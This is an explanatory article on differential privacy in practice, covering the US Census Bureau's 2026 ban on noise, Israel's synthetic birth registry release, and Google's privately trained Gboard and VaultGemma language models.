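| D | 7 | 10 | hidden | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

Rounding hides the one person in block A from most readers. But it follows a fixed rule, so someone who knows of four members in a block can tell that there is at least one more if the published count is 10 instead of 0. Wikimedia's old publication threshold had the same weakness. Rounding also introduces errors, here 3 people in block D.

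The agency has to suppress more than the count at risk. If it hid only block A's count, a reader could subtract the other three counts from the total and find that A's count is 1. It therefore hides block D's count as well, but a resident of D who knows that seven people live there can still work out A's count.

Swapping moved the person in block A to block C. The table looks complete and plausible, but readers cannot know which counts are wrong or by how much. With noise, the agency can publish the typical size of the error, and analysts can account for it. Fitting makes the table look tidier but the error harder to account for.

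Rounding and grouping are safest when an agency publishes a single table. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), an open letter written by one of the inventors of differential privacy and co-signed by other researchers, shows how grouped figures can fail to protect privacy when they are combined. In its example, the towns of North Bend and South Bend each have one brewery and one bottling company. To protect the four firms, the agency publishes staff numbers only for pairs. Suppose these are 17 for the two North Bend firms, 38 for the two South Bend firms, 42 for the breweries, 13 for the bottlers, and 20 for the two firms with public shareholders (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler).

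The four firms employ 17 + 38 = 55 people, so the two firms without public shareholders employ 35. The figures for North Bend and for breweries add up to 59, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and each of those two firms once. Subtracting 35 leaves 24, which is twice the brewery's employment, so it has 12 employees. Every published figure covered two firms, but a reader can still work out the exact number for one. The census reconstruction works the same way with more equations.

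### The dispute over the order

The Department's stated reason is accuracy. Its spokesperson told NPR, in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), that the order would "maintain public confidence in our data". The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) refers to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Jarosz and colleagues report that in August officials also justified the order on the grounds that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain to users.

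Critics had been making a fuller case against noise since March 2021, when Alabama sued to stop the method. The state argued that the Bureau would deliberately give states wrong block populations for drawing districts. A panel of federal judges refused to block it that June. Many demographers agreed that figures altered on purpose are a poor basis for law and research, particularly in small places, and that the Bureau had exaggerated the threat of reconstruction. The Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, who now heads the White House budget office, complained that even a citizenship question would not reveal individuals' status as long as the Bureau used differential privacy.

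Dwork replies in her letter that the law requires the Bureau to conceal this kind of personal detail. She calls the order political and argues that it returns the Bureau to the methods of the early 1970s, which were adequate for national totals but not for detailed local figures. Statisticians developed methods of adding noise because users kept asking for finer data that the law would not let agencies publish unprotected.

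The critics of noise are right about small areas, where the errors are real and the fitting can push them in one direction. But they would need a method that does better there, and the order doesn't provide one. Acting Director George Cook said in August that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed, and that the law forbids publishing figures that allow re-identification, including through reconstruction. The Bureau therefore still recognizes the danger that led it to adopt noise. To prevent reconstruction on its own, coarsening must remove most of the block-level detail whose accuracy the critics were defending.

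The officials described the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality as a policy question that political leaders may decide. Several people in the audience agreed that giving accuracy priority is a policy choice, but considered the choice of method a technical one for the agency's experts. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* makes a similar distinction and adds that a policy can require more than any method can achieve. The Census Bureau had been considering methods before the order. Its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten candidates for protecting block populations in 2030: two forms of suppression, two of rounding, three of swapping, synthetic data, and two ways of adding noise. The order rules out six of them.

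### Data the Bureau can no longer publish

*Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that officials at the August conference confirmed that the Bureau would withdraw entire datasets from publication, but denied any political aim. One official said that small groups are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Noise does hurt small groups the most, as NIST's guidelines illustrate, but coarsening usually removes a small group from the table altogether.

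The redistricting file will probably change most. Officials pointed out that the Bureau last published this file without noise after the 1980 census. The 1980 version had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the 2030 file would need a complete redesign with drastically less detail, and that most mapmakers would probably find it unusable.

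The order first affected users within two months. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of incomes, housing and work, without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, blamed the order in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce. In October the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the release for 29 October and kept the usual minimum of 65,000 residents for an area's main estimates. The survey's five-year averages, which also cover small places, will change gradually, and the 2029 edition will be the first without any noisy year.

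The ban affects other products unevenly. Most of the Bureau's main economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change. The BEA had been about to use noise for its company surveys but chose aggregation and rounding instead, which it says lets it publish more data. Twelve states supply employment records to the Bureau under agreements that require noise, so the Bureau will keep adding it to the resulting statistics until it renegotiates. Figures already published, including the whole 2020 census, will not change.

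The plans for 2030 also depend on which questions the census includes. On 9 September the Bureau proposed to drop the questions on race and ethnicity and to leave noncitizens without a green card out of the counts used to allocate House seats. *Census Bureau Announces Sweeping Changes to Decennial Census* (Census Project, 2026) gives 13 October as the deadline for comments, and *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) describes a dispute that was still growing on 1 November. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked planning documents cite the ban on noise as a reason to drop the questions. Without race and ethnicity, the redistricting table would shrink from 2,016 cells to 16, and reconstruction would reveal much less. Mapmakers would also lose the figures they use to check whether a district gives minority voters a fair chance.

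The courts have not settled whether the Bureau may use noise. Student and youth Republican groups in Florida sued in September 2025 over differential privacy and over imputation, the Bureau's method of filling in people it could not reach. The administration that later issued the ban asked the court to dismiss the case, and the judges did so in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. A new complaint attacked only imputation, and the judges dismissed that too in July. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, where noise is no longer at issue. In *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues argue for the government that the ruling should stand.

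The Bureau plans to publish a trial version of the 2030 tables, made with its new methods, in mid-2027. It plans to release a simulated file of unprotected records at the same time, so that outsiders can measure how accurate the protected tables are and how well they resist attack.

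## Israel's birth registry: choosing with the data's users

Before Israel's Ministry of Health settled on a privacy budget for releasing records of the country's 2014 live births, the data's future users agreed on how good the data had to be. The US Census Bureau, by contrast, picked a method, showed users the results and raised the budget when they complained. *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) describes the ministry's release, which Hod and Canetti designed with people inside and outside the ministry. The paper gives the release date as February 2024, although an earlier conference talk, *Designing the Pilot Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2023), gave it as July 2023.

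The registry is valuable to medical researchers, demographers and health planners, but it is also sensitive. A row with the mother's age, the number of children she has had, the month of birth, and the baby's sex, weight and week of gestation could be enough for a neighbour to recognise the family and learn that the baby was born ten weeks early.

### One file instead of tables or a query service

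The users wanted a file with one row per birth that they could open in the software they already used. A fixed set of tables would have covered only questions that somebody had thought of in advance. With a query service like LinkedIn's, the ministry would have had to turn researchers away once the privacy budget ran out.

The ministry instead published synthetic data, artificial records drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. If the program that builds the model satisfies differential privacy, the published data does too, because drawing records from the model is post-processing. Researchers can then run any number of analyses on the data without adding to the privacy loss.

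Such a file has too many possible combinations of values to be made by adding noise to the count of each one and writing out the result as rows. Suppose the file has 12 months, two sexes, ten age bands, ten values for the number of children, 15 for the week of gestation and 30 for weight. That makes 1.08 million combinations for roughly 170,000 births, so at least 910,000 combinations are empty. With Laplace noise at ε = 4, about 7% of the empty ones would round up to one or more, adding more than 60,000 false births to the file.

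PrivBayes, the algorithm behind the released file, avoids this by using small tables. Zhang, Cormode and colleagues published it in 2014. It works in three steps:

1. It arranges the columns in an order and chooses, for each one, a few earlier columns that help to predict it. The choice is random but favours strong relationships, so that no single record can decide it.
2. It counts the combinations within each of these small groups of columns and adds noise to the counts.
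3. It draws artificial births column by column. For example, it might draw a week of gestation first, then a sex, and then a weight from the noisy weights of babies with that sex and week.

A table of weight by sex and week would have 900 cells averaging about 190 births each, so noise of a few births would do little harm. But the file can contain only the relationships that the model kept. If the model draws weight from sex and week alone, then among girls born in week 38, the mother's age will have no connection with the baby's weight, even if it does in the real data. A researcher who looks for such a connection will not find one and may publish that none exists. Ordinary margins of error don't account for this, because their formulas assume that the rows are real observations.

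*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) objects for this reason to vendors' proposals to share synthetic records instead of patients' data in the European Health Data Space, a European Union scheme for sharing health data across borders. The paper argues that synthetic data is unsuitable for such broad purposes when the results need to be valid. This criticism applies less to the birth file because its designers asked which analyses mattered and checked them, but it still applies to any other analysis.

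### One birth, with mother and baby together

The protected unit is one registry record of a singleton birth (one baby). The guarantee covers both the mother and the baby, since removing the record removes everything the file's makers know about them.

This arrangement would not work for multiple births, because a mother of twins would appear in two records and a mother of triplets in three. By the rule for groups, a guarantee of ε = 9.98 for one record becomes 19.96 for two. To protect mothers of twins as strongly as other mothers, the ministry would have had to double the noise for all births, so it left out multiple births.

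Twins tend to be born early and weigh little, so excluding them makes the file less useful for some purposes. For example, the national share of premature births calculated from it will be too low. Even with the exclusion, a woman who had one baby in January and another in December of the same year appears twice, so her privacy guarantee is weaker.

### What the file had to get right

In their talk, Hod and Canetti list four requirements from the discussions with stakeholders: a file of rows, accurate statistics, records that resemble real ones, and privacy both as a formal guarantee and as the stakeholders understood it.

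The third requirement, which Hod and Canetti call faithfulness, is unusual. A file with accurate totals can still contain absurd rows. Suppose the real data has two babies born in week 28, weighing 1,100 and 1,200 grams, and two born in week 40, weighing 3,400 and 3,500. If an artificial file swapped the first and third weights, the number of births in each week and at each weight would be exactly right. But the file would contain a 3,400-gram baby born three months early, and a doctor who noticed that row would stop trusting the file.

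To measure faithfulness, one pairs each artificial record with a different real one so that as many pairs as possible are close in every column. The measure is the share of close pairs, which is 50% in the example. It suits differential privacy well because one real birth can change the number of close pairs by at most one.

It rewards rows that look like real people, which may seem to work against privacy. But PrivBayes doesn't copy rows, and with only six coarse columns many artificial births will match a real one by chance. A mother who finds a row with her own details may still feel exposed, even if the row would have been just as likely without her. The differential privacy guarantee doesn't address that impression, so a publisher has to consider it separately.

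The stakeholders turned the requirements into a list of acceptance criteria, each with a measurement and a threshold. A candidate file had to pass all of them. The ministry could therefore determine definitively when the data was accurate enough, a question the census officials faced repeatedly. Because the users had committed to the criteria, they could not easily demand more accuracy once they had seen the result.

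### The privacy cost of choosing

The designers still had to decide how to group values such as weight, which algorithm to use and what settings to give it. They could narrow the options without using the Israeli data, because the United States publishes detailed records of its births, and settings that fail on American births will probably fail on Israeli ones. But only a test on the real registry could show whether a file met the criteria.

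Such tests use up privacy budget. Suppose the ministry made 100 files, each at ε = 4, compared them with the real births and published the best. The choice would depend on the real data, and a file might win because it happened to reproduce a few unusual births well. The guarantee of ε = 4 for each file doesn't cover that choice. Wikimedia's team left the privacy loss from such tests out of its stated guarantee.

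The safe way to count is to add everything up. Each attempt costs 4 for the file and 0.99 for checking it, and 100 attempts would cost 499. Hod and Canetti instead used a method for private selection that Liu and Talwar published in 2019:

1. Fix the list of possible settings and the thresholds in advance.
2. Pick one setting at random and generate a file with it at ε = 4.
3. Measure the file against the criteria, with noise added to the results, at ε = 0.99.
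4. If the noisy results clear every threshold, publish the file and the results. Otherwise discard both and return to step 2.

The total loss is 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98, however many attempts fail. The reason fits in one line. Let p(x) be the probability that a single attempt produces file x and that x passes, and let P be the probability that an attempt produces any passing file. Since the program repeats until something passes, it publishes x with probability

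p(x) / P.

One birth can change p(x) by a factor of at most e^4.99, and P by at most the same factor. In the worst case one rises while the other falls, so the ratio changes by at most e^9.98. (The full method also gives up with a small probability after each failure, so that it can't run forever. This doesn't alter the bound.)

The method works only if the failures stay secret, including how many there were. If the designers looked at the failed files and then relaxed a threshold, the proof would no longer apply, and they would have to spend more privacy budget on a new search. They therefore have good reason to agree on the criteria first.

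Private selection uses as much of the privacy budget as adding up the privacy losses of every attempt when there are two attempts, and less when there are three or more. It still uses more than a single attempt would. If the designers had trusted their tests on American data enough to make one file and publish it unchecked, they could have used the whole budget of 9.98 on that file, with about 40% as much noise. They accepted the extra noise so that they could check that the file was good enough.

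The 0.99 of the privacy budget set aside for checking is enough to check some criteria accurately, but not others. If five checks shared it equally, a check of faithfulness would be accurate to within about 15 births out of 170,000. Average weights are harder to check, because one baby can change a sum by up to about 5 kilograms. In 19 cases out of 20, the noise would shift the average by at most about 4 grams for a group of 17,000 babies, but by up to 380 grams for a group of 200. Private checks are therefore least informative for criteria about small groups.

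The released file passed every criterion, because the program publishes only files that do. The checks are noisy, though, so a file that narrowly missed a threshold could still pass. The ministry could also publish the measured errors, because the privacy budget of 9.98 already covers them. Most deployments give users less information about accuracy. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) found that the entries in a public list of deployments largely lack measures of accuracy, so some practitioners guessed at it from details such as population size.

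### Flaws in the software

The proof applies only if the program correctly implements the mathematics. Hod and Canetti found that the available software did not always do so, and they patched it before using it on the registry.

Some programs for synthetic data take the range of each column from the real records without adding noise, so the heaviest artificial baby weighs exactly as much as the heaviest real one. The ministry can avoid this by fixing the categories in advance, with an open-ended one at the top. Other programs draw their noise with ordinary computer arithmetic, which NIST's guidelines list as a hazard.

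A more recent free library, *dpmm* (Mahiou, Dizche and colleagues, 2025), aims to extend the privacy guarantee to the whole process, including the steps around the algorithm where leaks tend to occur. It includes PrivBayes and two newer algorithms of the same family, MST and AIM, which also build their models from small noisy tables.

### Is 9.98 acceptable?

The formal limit at ε = 9.98 is very weak, since it would allow a suspicion of 1% about one birth to rise to 99.5%. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), which came from a panel of specialists, concludes that a privacy budget can't be interpreted unless it is close to zero.

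The designers justified the ε of 9.98 partly by precedent. They aimed to stay below 10, using the list of deployments on the blog Ted is writing things as their benchmark. The figure looks moderate beside the 2020 census, whose first file alone has an ε of 19.61. Precedent is a weak argument, however, when the earlier choices lack a justification of their own, and the figures on such a list apply to different units of privacy. Google's dataset on searches for medical symptoms has an ε of 1.68, but this covers one day of one user's searches, so someone who searches on six days has a total privacy loss of more than 10. The birth release does fairly well once the unit is considered, since its 9.98 covers all the information in the file about a birth.

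How the file was made gives a better argument. Half of the 9.98 covers the worst case in private selection, in which one birth makes a particular file much more likely and a pass much less likely at the same time. A single attempt uses at most 4.99, of which the file accounts for 4. This is still a loose guarantee, but the file also has some randomness that the accounting ignores, because attackers see only births drawn from the noisy tables. If a category's expected count is 100 births, the drawing alone will typically shift the number in the file by ten. An attacker who knows every other birth and uses that count to guess whether a certain baby is among the 100 will be right about 52% of the time.

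The real protection is probably far better than the formal guarantee for ordinary births, but it may not be for rare ones. In a category where the model predicts one birth or none, drawing records from the model adds little randomness, and mothers with the most unusual records are the easiest to recognise. A critic could fairly object that differential privacy exists to protect such people without relying on a guess about what attackers will try, and that with a privacy budget of 9.98 the ministry was relying on such a guess.

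### After the pilot

Hod and Canetti describe the release as a pilot and expected other years to follow, though none appears to have come out. Each new year released at the same budget would add to the privacy loss for women who gave birth more than once. A mother with children born in 2014, 2016 and 2018 would have a total privacy loss of about 30, and the file's column for the number of children would make her records easier to link.

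The team published its code as *Synthflow*, a program that lists the possible settings for a given budget, generates files, evaluates them and writes a report. Another ministry could reuse the procedure, but it might not have a foreign dataset as similar to its own as American birth records are to Israeli ones. In *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), a follow-up that Hod also worked on, the researchers asked language models to invent a substitute dataset from only the column names and their permitted values. The invented data worked well for pretraining classifiers before private training. It was less helpful for tuning generators of synthetic data, which is what the birth registry's designers had needed a substitute dataset for.

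## Training models on private text: Google's keyboard models and VaultGemma

A few small noisy tables were enough to model Israel's birth records, which have only six columns. A language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and no short list of tables can replace its training. Language models also memorise some of their training text. If one message in a million continues "my door code is" with a real code, the model may suggest that code to a stranger who types the same words. Google has used differential privacy to limit this risk in small models that learn from what people type on their phones and in VaultGemma, a larger model trained mostly on web pages, code and scientific articles.

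### Noise in every training step

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of examples and works out how to change every parameter so that the model predicts those examples better. The list of changes that a single example calls for is its gradient. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), modifies each step as follows:

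1. Put each example into the batch at random, with a fixed probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a cap C, shrink it to C.
3. Add up the capped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
4. Divide the result by the batch size and change the parameters accordingly.
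5. At the end, calculate the total privacy loss from q, the noise multiplier σ and the number of steps.

The second step, contribution bounding, ensures that one example can change the sum by at most C. The noise is proportional to C, so C does not affect the privacy guarantee.

A single training step reveals little, but training can take tens of thousands of steps, and the calculated total privacy loss depends heavily on how one adds up the losses from each step. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners, describes a case with a million training examples, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1, so one pass through the data takes 200 steps. The figures in the last two rows of the table come from the guide, and those in the first two follow from the formula for Gaussian noise.

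| How the accountant treats an example | ε after 1 pass | ε after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| It is in every batch | 166 | 10,700 |
| It is in one batch per pass, and the attacker may know which | 4.9 | 97 |
| It is in random batches (older Rényi accounting) | 1.2 | 4.95 |
| It is in random batches (newer numerical accounting) | 0.59 | 4.62 |

All values are for δ = 10⁻⁶, and the noise is the same in every row. Random sampling reduces the privacy loss because the attacker does not know which steps used a given example. If a step has a privacy loss of ε for the examples in its batch, and each example has a probability q of being in the batch, the loss for the whole dataset is ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 1/200, a loss of 1 falls to 0.0086. The benefit is smaller for large losses, and a loss of 10 falls only to 4.7.

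### Gboard: one phone as the unit

The language models in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, suggest the next word, offer longer completions and rank the words a typist may have meant. They have only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, so they can run on a phone. Google trains them by federated learning, which leaves people's text on their phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's text, caps the magnitude of the change to the model and sends back only that change. The server adds up the changes, adds noise and updates the model.

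The cap applies to everything a phone contributes in a round, so the unit of privacy is a device and all the text on it. For someone who types on only one device, this is user-level privacy. If the person also uses a tablet that takes part just as often, their ρ can be four times as high.

Google cannot pick the phones at random, because a phone takes part only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so the benefit of random sampling is not available. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method Google uses instead, DP-FTRL. The current model is roughly the starting model plus the total of all updates so far, so only this running total has to be accurate. With fresh noise in every round, the error in the total after 1,023 rounds is 32 times the error of a single round. DP-FTRL instead adds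 noise to the sums of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and any total up to that point consists of at most ten blocks. Each block needs more noise, because every update appears in up to ten of them, but if each phone takes part once, the error in the total is still about a third as large for the same ρ. Later versions choose the noise so that the noise in each round partly cancels the noise from earlier rounds.

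Without random sampling, the privacy loss depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds lie between its turns. A timer on the phone controls both. In 2022 a phone in Spain had to wait one day before it could take part again, and the Spanish next-word model had a ρ of 0.81. A six-day wait lowered ρ to 0.35.

| Next-word model | Phones (millions) | Rounds | Most turns per phone | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
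|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 13.7 |
| French, France | 2.79 | 1,280 | 5 | 0.89 | 9.0 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 5.4 |
| English, US | 13 | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (2023) | 16.6 | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 | 6.2 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (2024) | 16.6 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.99 |

People in Portugal have the weakest guarantee because there are few of them. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 in each round, some phones must take part again within 128 rounds, however long the timer runs. In practice, some did so after only 54.

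*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ε values from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 models, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Ted lists ε values from 0.69 to 10.61 for Gboard because he converts the same ρ values, 0.014 to 1.86, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

### What Google gave up for these guarantees

Google strengthened the privacy guarantee mostly by using more computation. It first ran simulations on public posts from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers' questions, to find how much noise it could add without making a model much worse. It then increased the noise and the number of phones per round in proportion. A run with 500 phones per round and σ = 0.54 produced a model of about the same quality as a run with 6,500 phones and σ = 7, because both have the same amount of noise per phone, but the second run has a much stronger guarantee. For the Brazilian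 model of 2024, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round.

In live tests, the private models did about as well as earlier neural models trained without differential privacy. In the United States, people accepted the private model's suggestions 0.39% less often, and in Brazil 0.18% more often. In five European countries, the private models replaced simpler models based on counts of word sequences, and accuracy rose by 8 to 12%.

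Google traded privacy for quality when it decided how long to train. After 1,240 rounds, the Spanish model predicted the next word about as well as its predecessor, and stopping there would have given a stronger privacy guarantee. Google continued to 1,900 rounds because the keyboard's longer completions kept improving. They appeared 4% more often than with the old model after 1,240 rounds and 10% more often after 1,900.

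Better noise can reduce the privacy loss without making the keyboard noticeably worse. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that a newer form of cancelling noise lowered ε for an Indonesian model from 9.29 to 3.93, while typing speed and corrections hardly changed.

Each guarantee covers a single training run. In Spain, Google trained a next-word model with ρ = 0.35 and a ranking model with ρ = 0.89 on phones from the same population. A phone that took part in both has a total ρ of 1.24, or an ε of about 10.9, and training new versions adds to that total. Google also adds the noise on its own server, so people have to trust Google to add it. For two models, it used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the phones' changes. This made training notably slower.

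### The three tiers of 2023

Ponomareva and colleagues sorted values of ε for machine learning into three tiers, which Google still used in 2024 to describe its keyboard models:

| Tier | ε | Their description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1 | strong formal guarantee |
| 2 | up to 10 | reasonable guarantee |
| 3 | above 10 | weak or no formal guarantee |

The tiers apply to everything a user contributed, and the advice is to aim for the lowest tier possible. A Tier 3 model needs further evidence, such as simulated attacks, before release.

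The limit of 10 came from practice. Ponomareva and colleagues call it a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" and say complex models still work acceptably at that value. They concede that such a guarantee "might seem dubious" if judged by the definition alone. But they point out that the calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every step, while developers usually release only the final one. That argument doesn't apply to Gboard, because the server sends the intermediate models to thousands of phones. Ponomareva and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained at far larger values leaked much less text than models trained without noise.

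Some of the guide's co-authors, including Xu and McMahan, also trained the Gboard models now described as "reasonable". NIST is stricter: it encourages a separate risk assessment for epsilon values above 1, while the guide calls for extra evidence only above 10.

According to Ted, Microsoft's rule for private machine learning is an ε of 4 for all of a user's contributions over six months. Since one person's data can be used to train many models, this protects people better than a separate budget for each training run, provided that the limit covers every model trained in the period. But the budget renews every six months, so the losses add up to an ε of 40 after five years.

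When the guide appeared, its authors knew of only one publicly stated guarantee for a production model trained on private data, the Spanish one of 2022. About a year later, Google had keyboard models in Tier 1. Large models trained privately from the beginning were in a worse state. The guide reports that a T5 language model lost 34% of its pretraining performance at ε = 6.06, with about 600 tokens of text as the protected unit. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

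### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, describing it as the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a sequence of 1,024 tokens as the unit of privacy.

The training data has 13 trillion tokens, enough for roughly 13 billion such sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, so a typical sequence was in about four batches. The noise multiplier was only 0.61, so ε would be about 11 for a single appearance if the attacker knew which batch contained the sequence. The ε for the whole training run is as low as 2 because the attacker doesn't know which of the 100,000 batches contained it.

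#### Why private models are small and their batches large

The team chose these settings with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's quality from its size and the length of its training. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) had trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They found that the best model size for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. The right settings also needed 5 to 100 times less computation than ordinary ones.

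The noise explains both findings. Learning is affected by the noise in the average gradient, which is σC divided by the batch size. For VaultGemma, that is about a millionth of C for each parameter, but over a billion parameters the noise has a combined length of about 0.04C. A model 100 times larger would have ten times as much total noise, 0.4C, while each sequence's gradient could still be no longer than C. To compensate, the developers would need batches ten times as large, and each sequence would take 100 times as much computation.

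Larger batches help only up to a point. While batches are a tiny share of the data, they can grow with hardly any increase in σ, so the noise in the average falls. Eventually each sequence is in so many batches that σ has to grow almost as fast as the batch, and the noise barely falls any further. McKenna and colleagues accordingly found that more computation sometimes brings little or no improvement unless the privacy budget or the dataset grows too.

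Their models learned to fill in missing words, which is a different task from VaultGemma's, so the VaultGemma Team refitted the formulas. The new formulas predicted the final training loss, a measure of prediction error, to within 1%. The team also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for larger batches. This reduced the computation needed for training, but it also determined how much text the guarantee protects as a single unit.

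#### A fact in one sequence or in many

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The formal limit is a little looser, since at ε = 2 an answer that the model would otherwise give 1% of the time could be given 7.4% of the time. The model may learn a fact that appears in many sequences, as it should for the capital of France.

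But the method can't tell common knowledge from a private fact that someone has repeated. For k sequences, the general rule for groups multiplies ε by k and δ by k · e^((k−1)ε):

| Sequences that contain the fact | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 20 | 0.07 |

At 12 sequences, δ exceeds 1, so the rule provides no guarantee. The actual protection may weaken more slowly, since the rule assumes the worst case, but that possibility isn't enough to rely on for someone whose name and illness appear on 50 web pages.

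Google draws documents from its sources with different weights, and the same document can also enter the training mixture up to seven times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit, so the third row of the table applies to a short document with seven copies. A long document may span several sequences, and one sequence may combine several short documents, which the guarantee then protects together. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that user-level privacy would be better where developers know who wrote what, but developers usually don't know this for web text.

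#### Memorisation and quality

To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when the team allowed differences of up to 10%, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison did at a detectable rate. This is good evidence that VaultGemma does not copy long passages, but a model could pass the test and still reveal a telephone number, which takes only a few tokens.

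VaultGemma performs far worse than ordinary models. The first three rows of the table come from the VaultGemma Team and cover school science questions, choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and trivia. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote encyclopedia articles on given topics and a program checked how many of the claims were supported by the real Wikipedia article.

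| Score in % | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion, from 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Continuations (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims, articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims, articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. On science topics it did no better than GPT-2, which is older than the articles in the test. Not all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data. Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, got 49.4% and 50.3% of its claims right.

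Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to measure how often a fact has to appear before the model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none, even at 60. These thresholds don't apply to VaultGemma, because the experiment had only 30 facts and VaultGemma's noise is spread over half a million sequences per step. VaultGemma probably does share the private models' tendency to state something false when they haven't learned a fact, which happens because the noise spreads their predictions over more possible words.

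VaultGemma was still the privately pretrained model that researchers chose to study in September and November 2026.

### Pretraining on "public" text

Google first trains Gboard's models on C4, a collection of public web pages. This saves about 1,000 rounds of training on people's typing and so lowers ρ. The stated privacy guarantee covers only the typing. The VaultGemma Team objects to this practice for large models because web pages also contain personal details, and calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. A model may have memorised someone's address in pretraining, and noise added in later training does not remove it.

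Defenders can reply that web text is already public, while phone keyboard input should be private to the typist. This is a fair defence of Gboard, whose small models can't store much. It is a weaker defence of a large model that can reproduce an obscure page for millions of people who would never have found it.

Public pretraining can also make private training look more effective than it is, if researchers test it on text that the model has already seen. To avoid this, Ramesh and colleagues used Wikipedia articles on AI that were newer than their model, GPT-J. Before any further training, 32.9% of its claims about these topics were correct. Ordinary training on the articles raised this to 37.7%, but after private training at ε = 8 the figure was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing from the articles.

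VaultGemma avoids the objection by adding noise throughout pretraining, although it uses a vocabulary that Google built without noise. Its guarantee covers only pretraining, so a hospital that continued training the model on patient notes would need to add noise again to protect them. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses VaultGemma to examine whether private pretraining affects what a model reveals about data used in later training.

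### Accounting for random batches that nobody drew

Most training programs shuffle the data once, often only within a small section at a time, and go through it in order, which is faster than drawing random batches. Ponomareva and colleagues report that in many papers, researchers trained models this way but calculated ε as if each batch were a fresh random sample. The mistake goes back to experiments in the 2016 paper that established DP-SGD for deep learning.

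The difference can be large. In the example with a million records, the reported figure after 100 passes would be 4.62, but the guarantee weakens to 97 if the attacker knows the order. For VaultGemma, four passes in a known order would give about 25 instead of 2. A secret random order gives some extra protection, and the true loss may be close to the figure for random sampling. But the best proofs for shuffling give weaker guarantees than those for sampling, so a developer who shuffles can't claim the lower figure.

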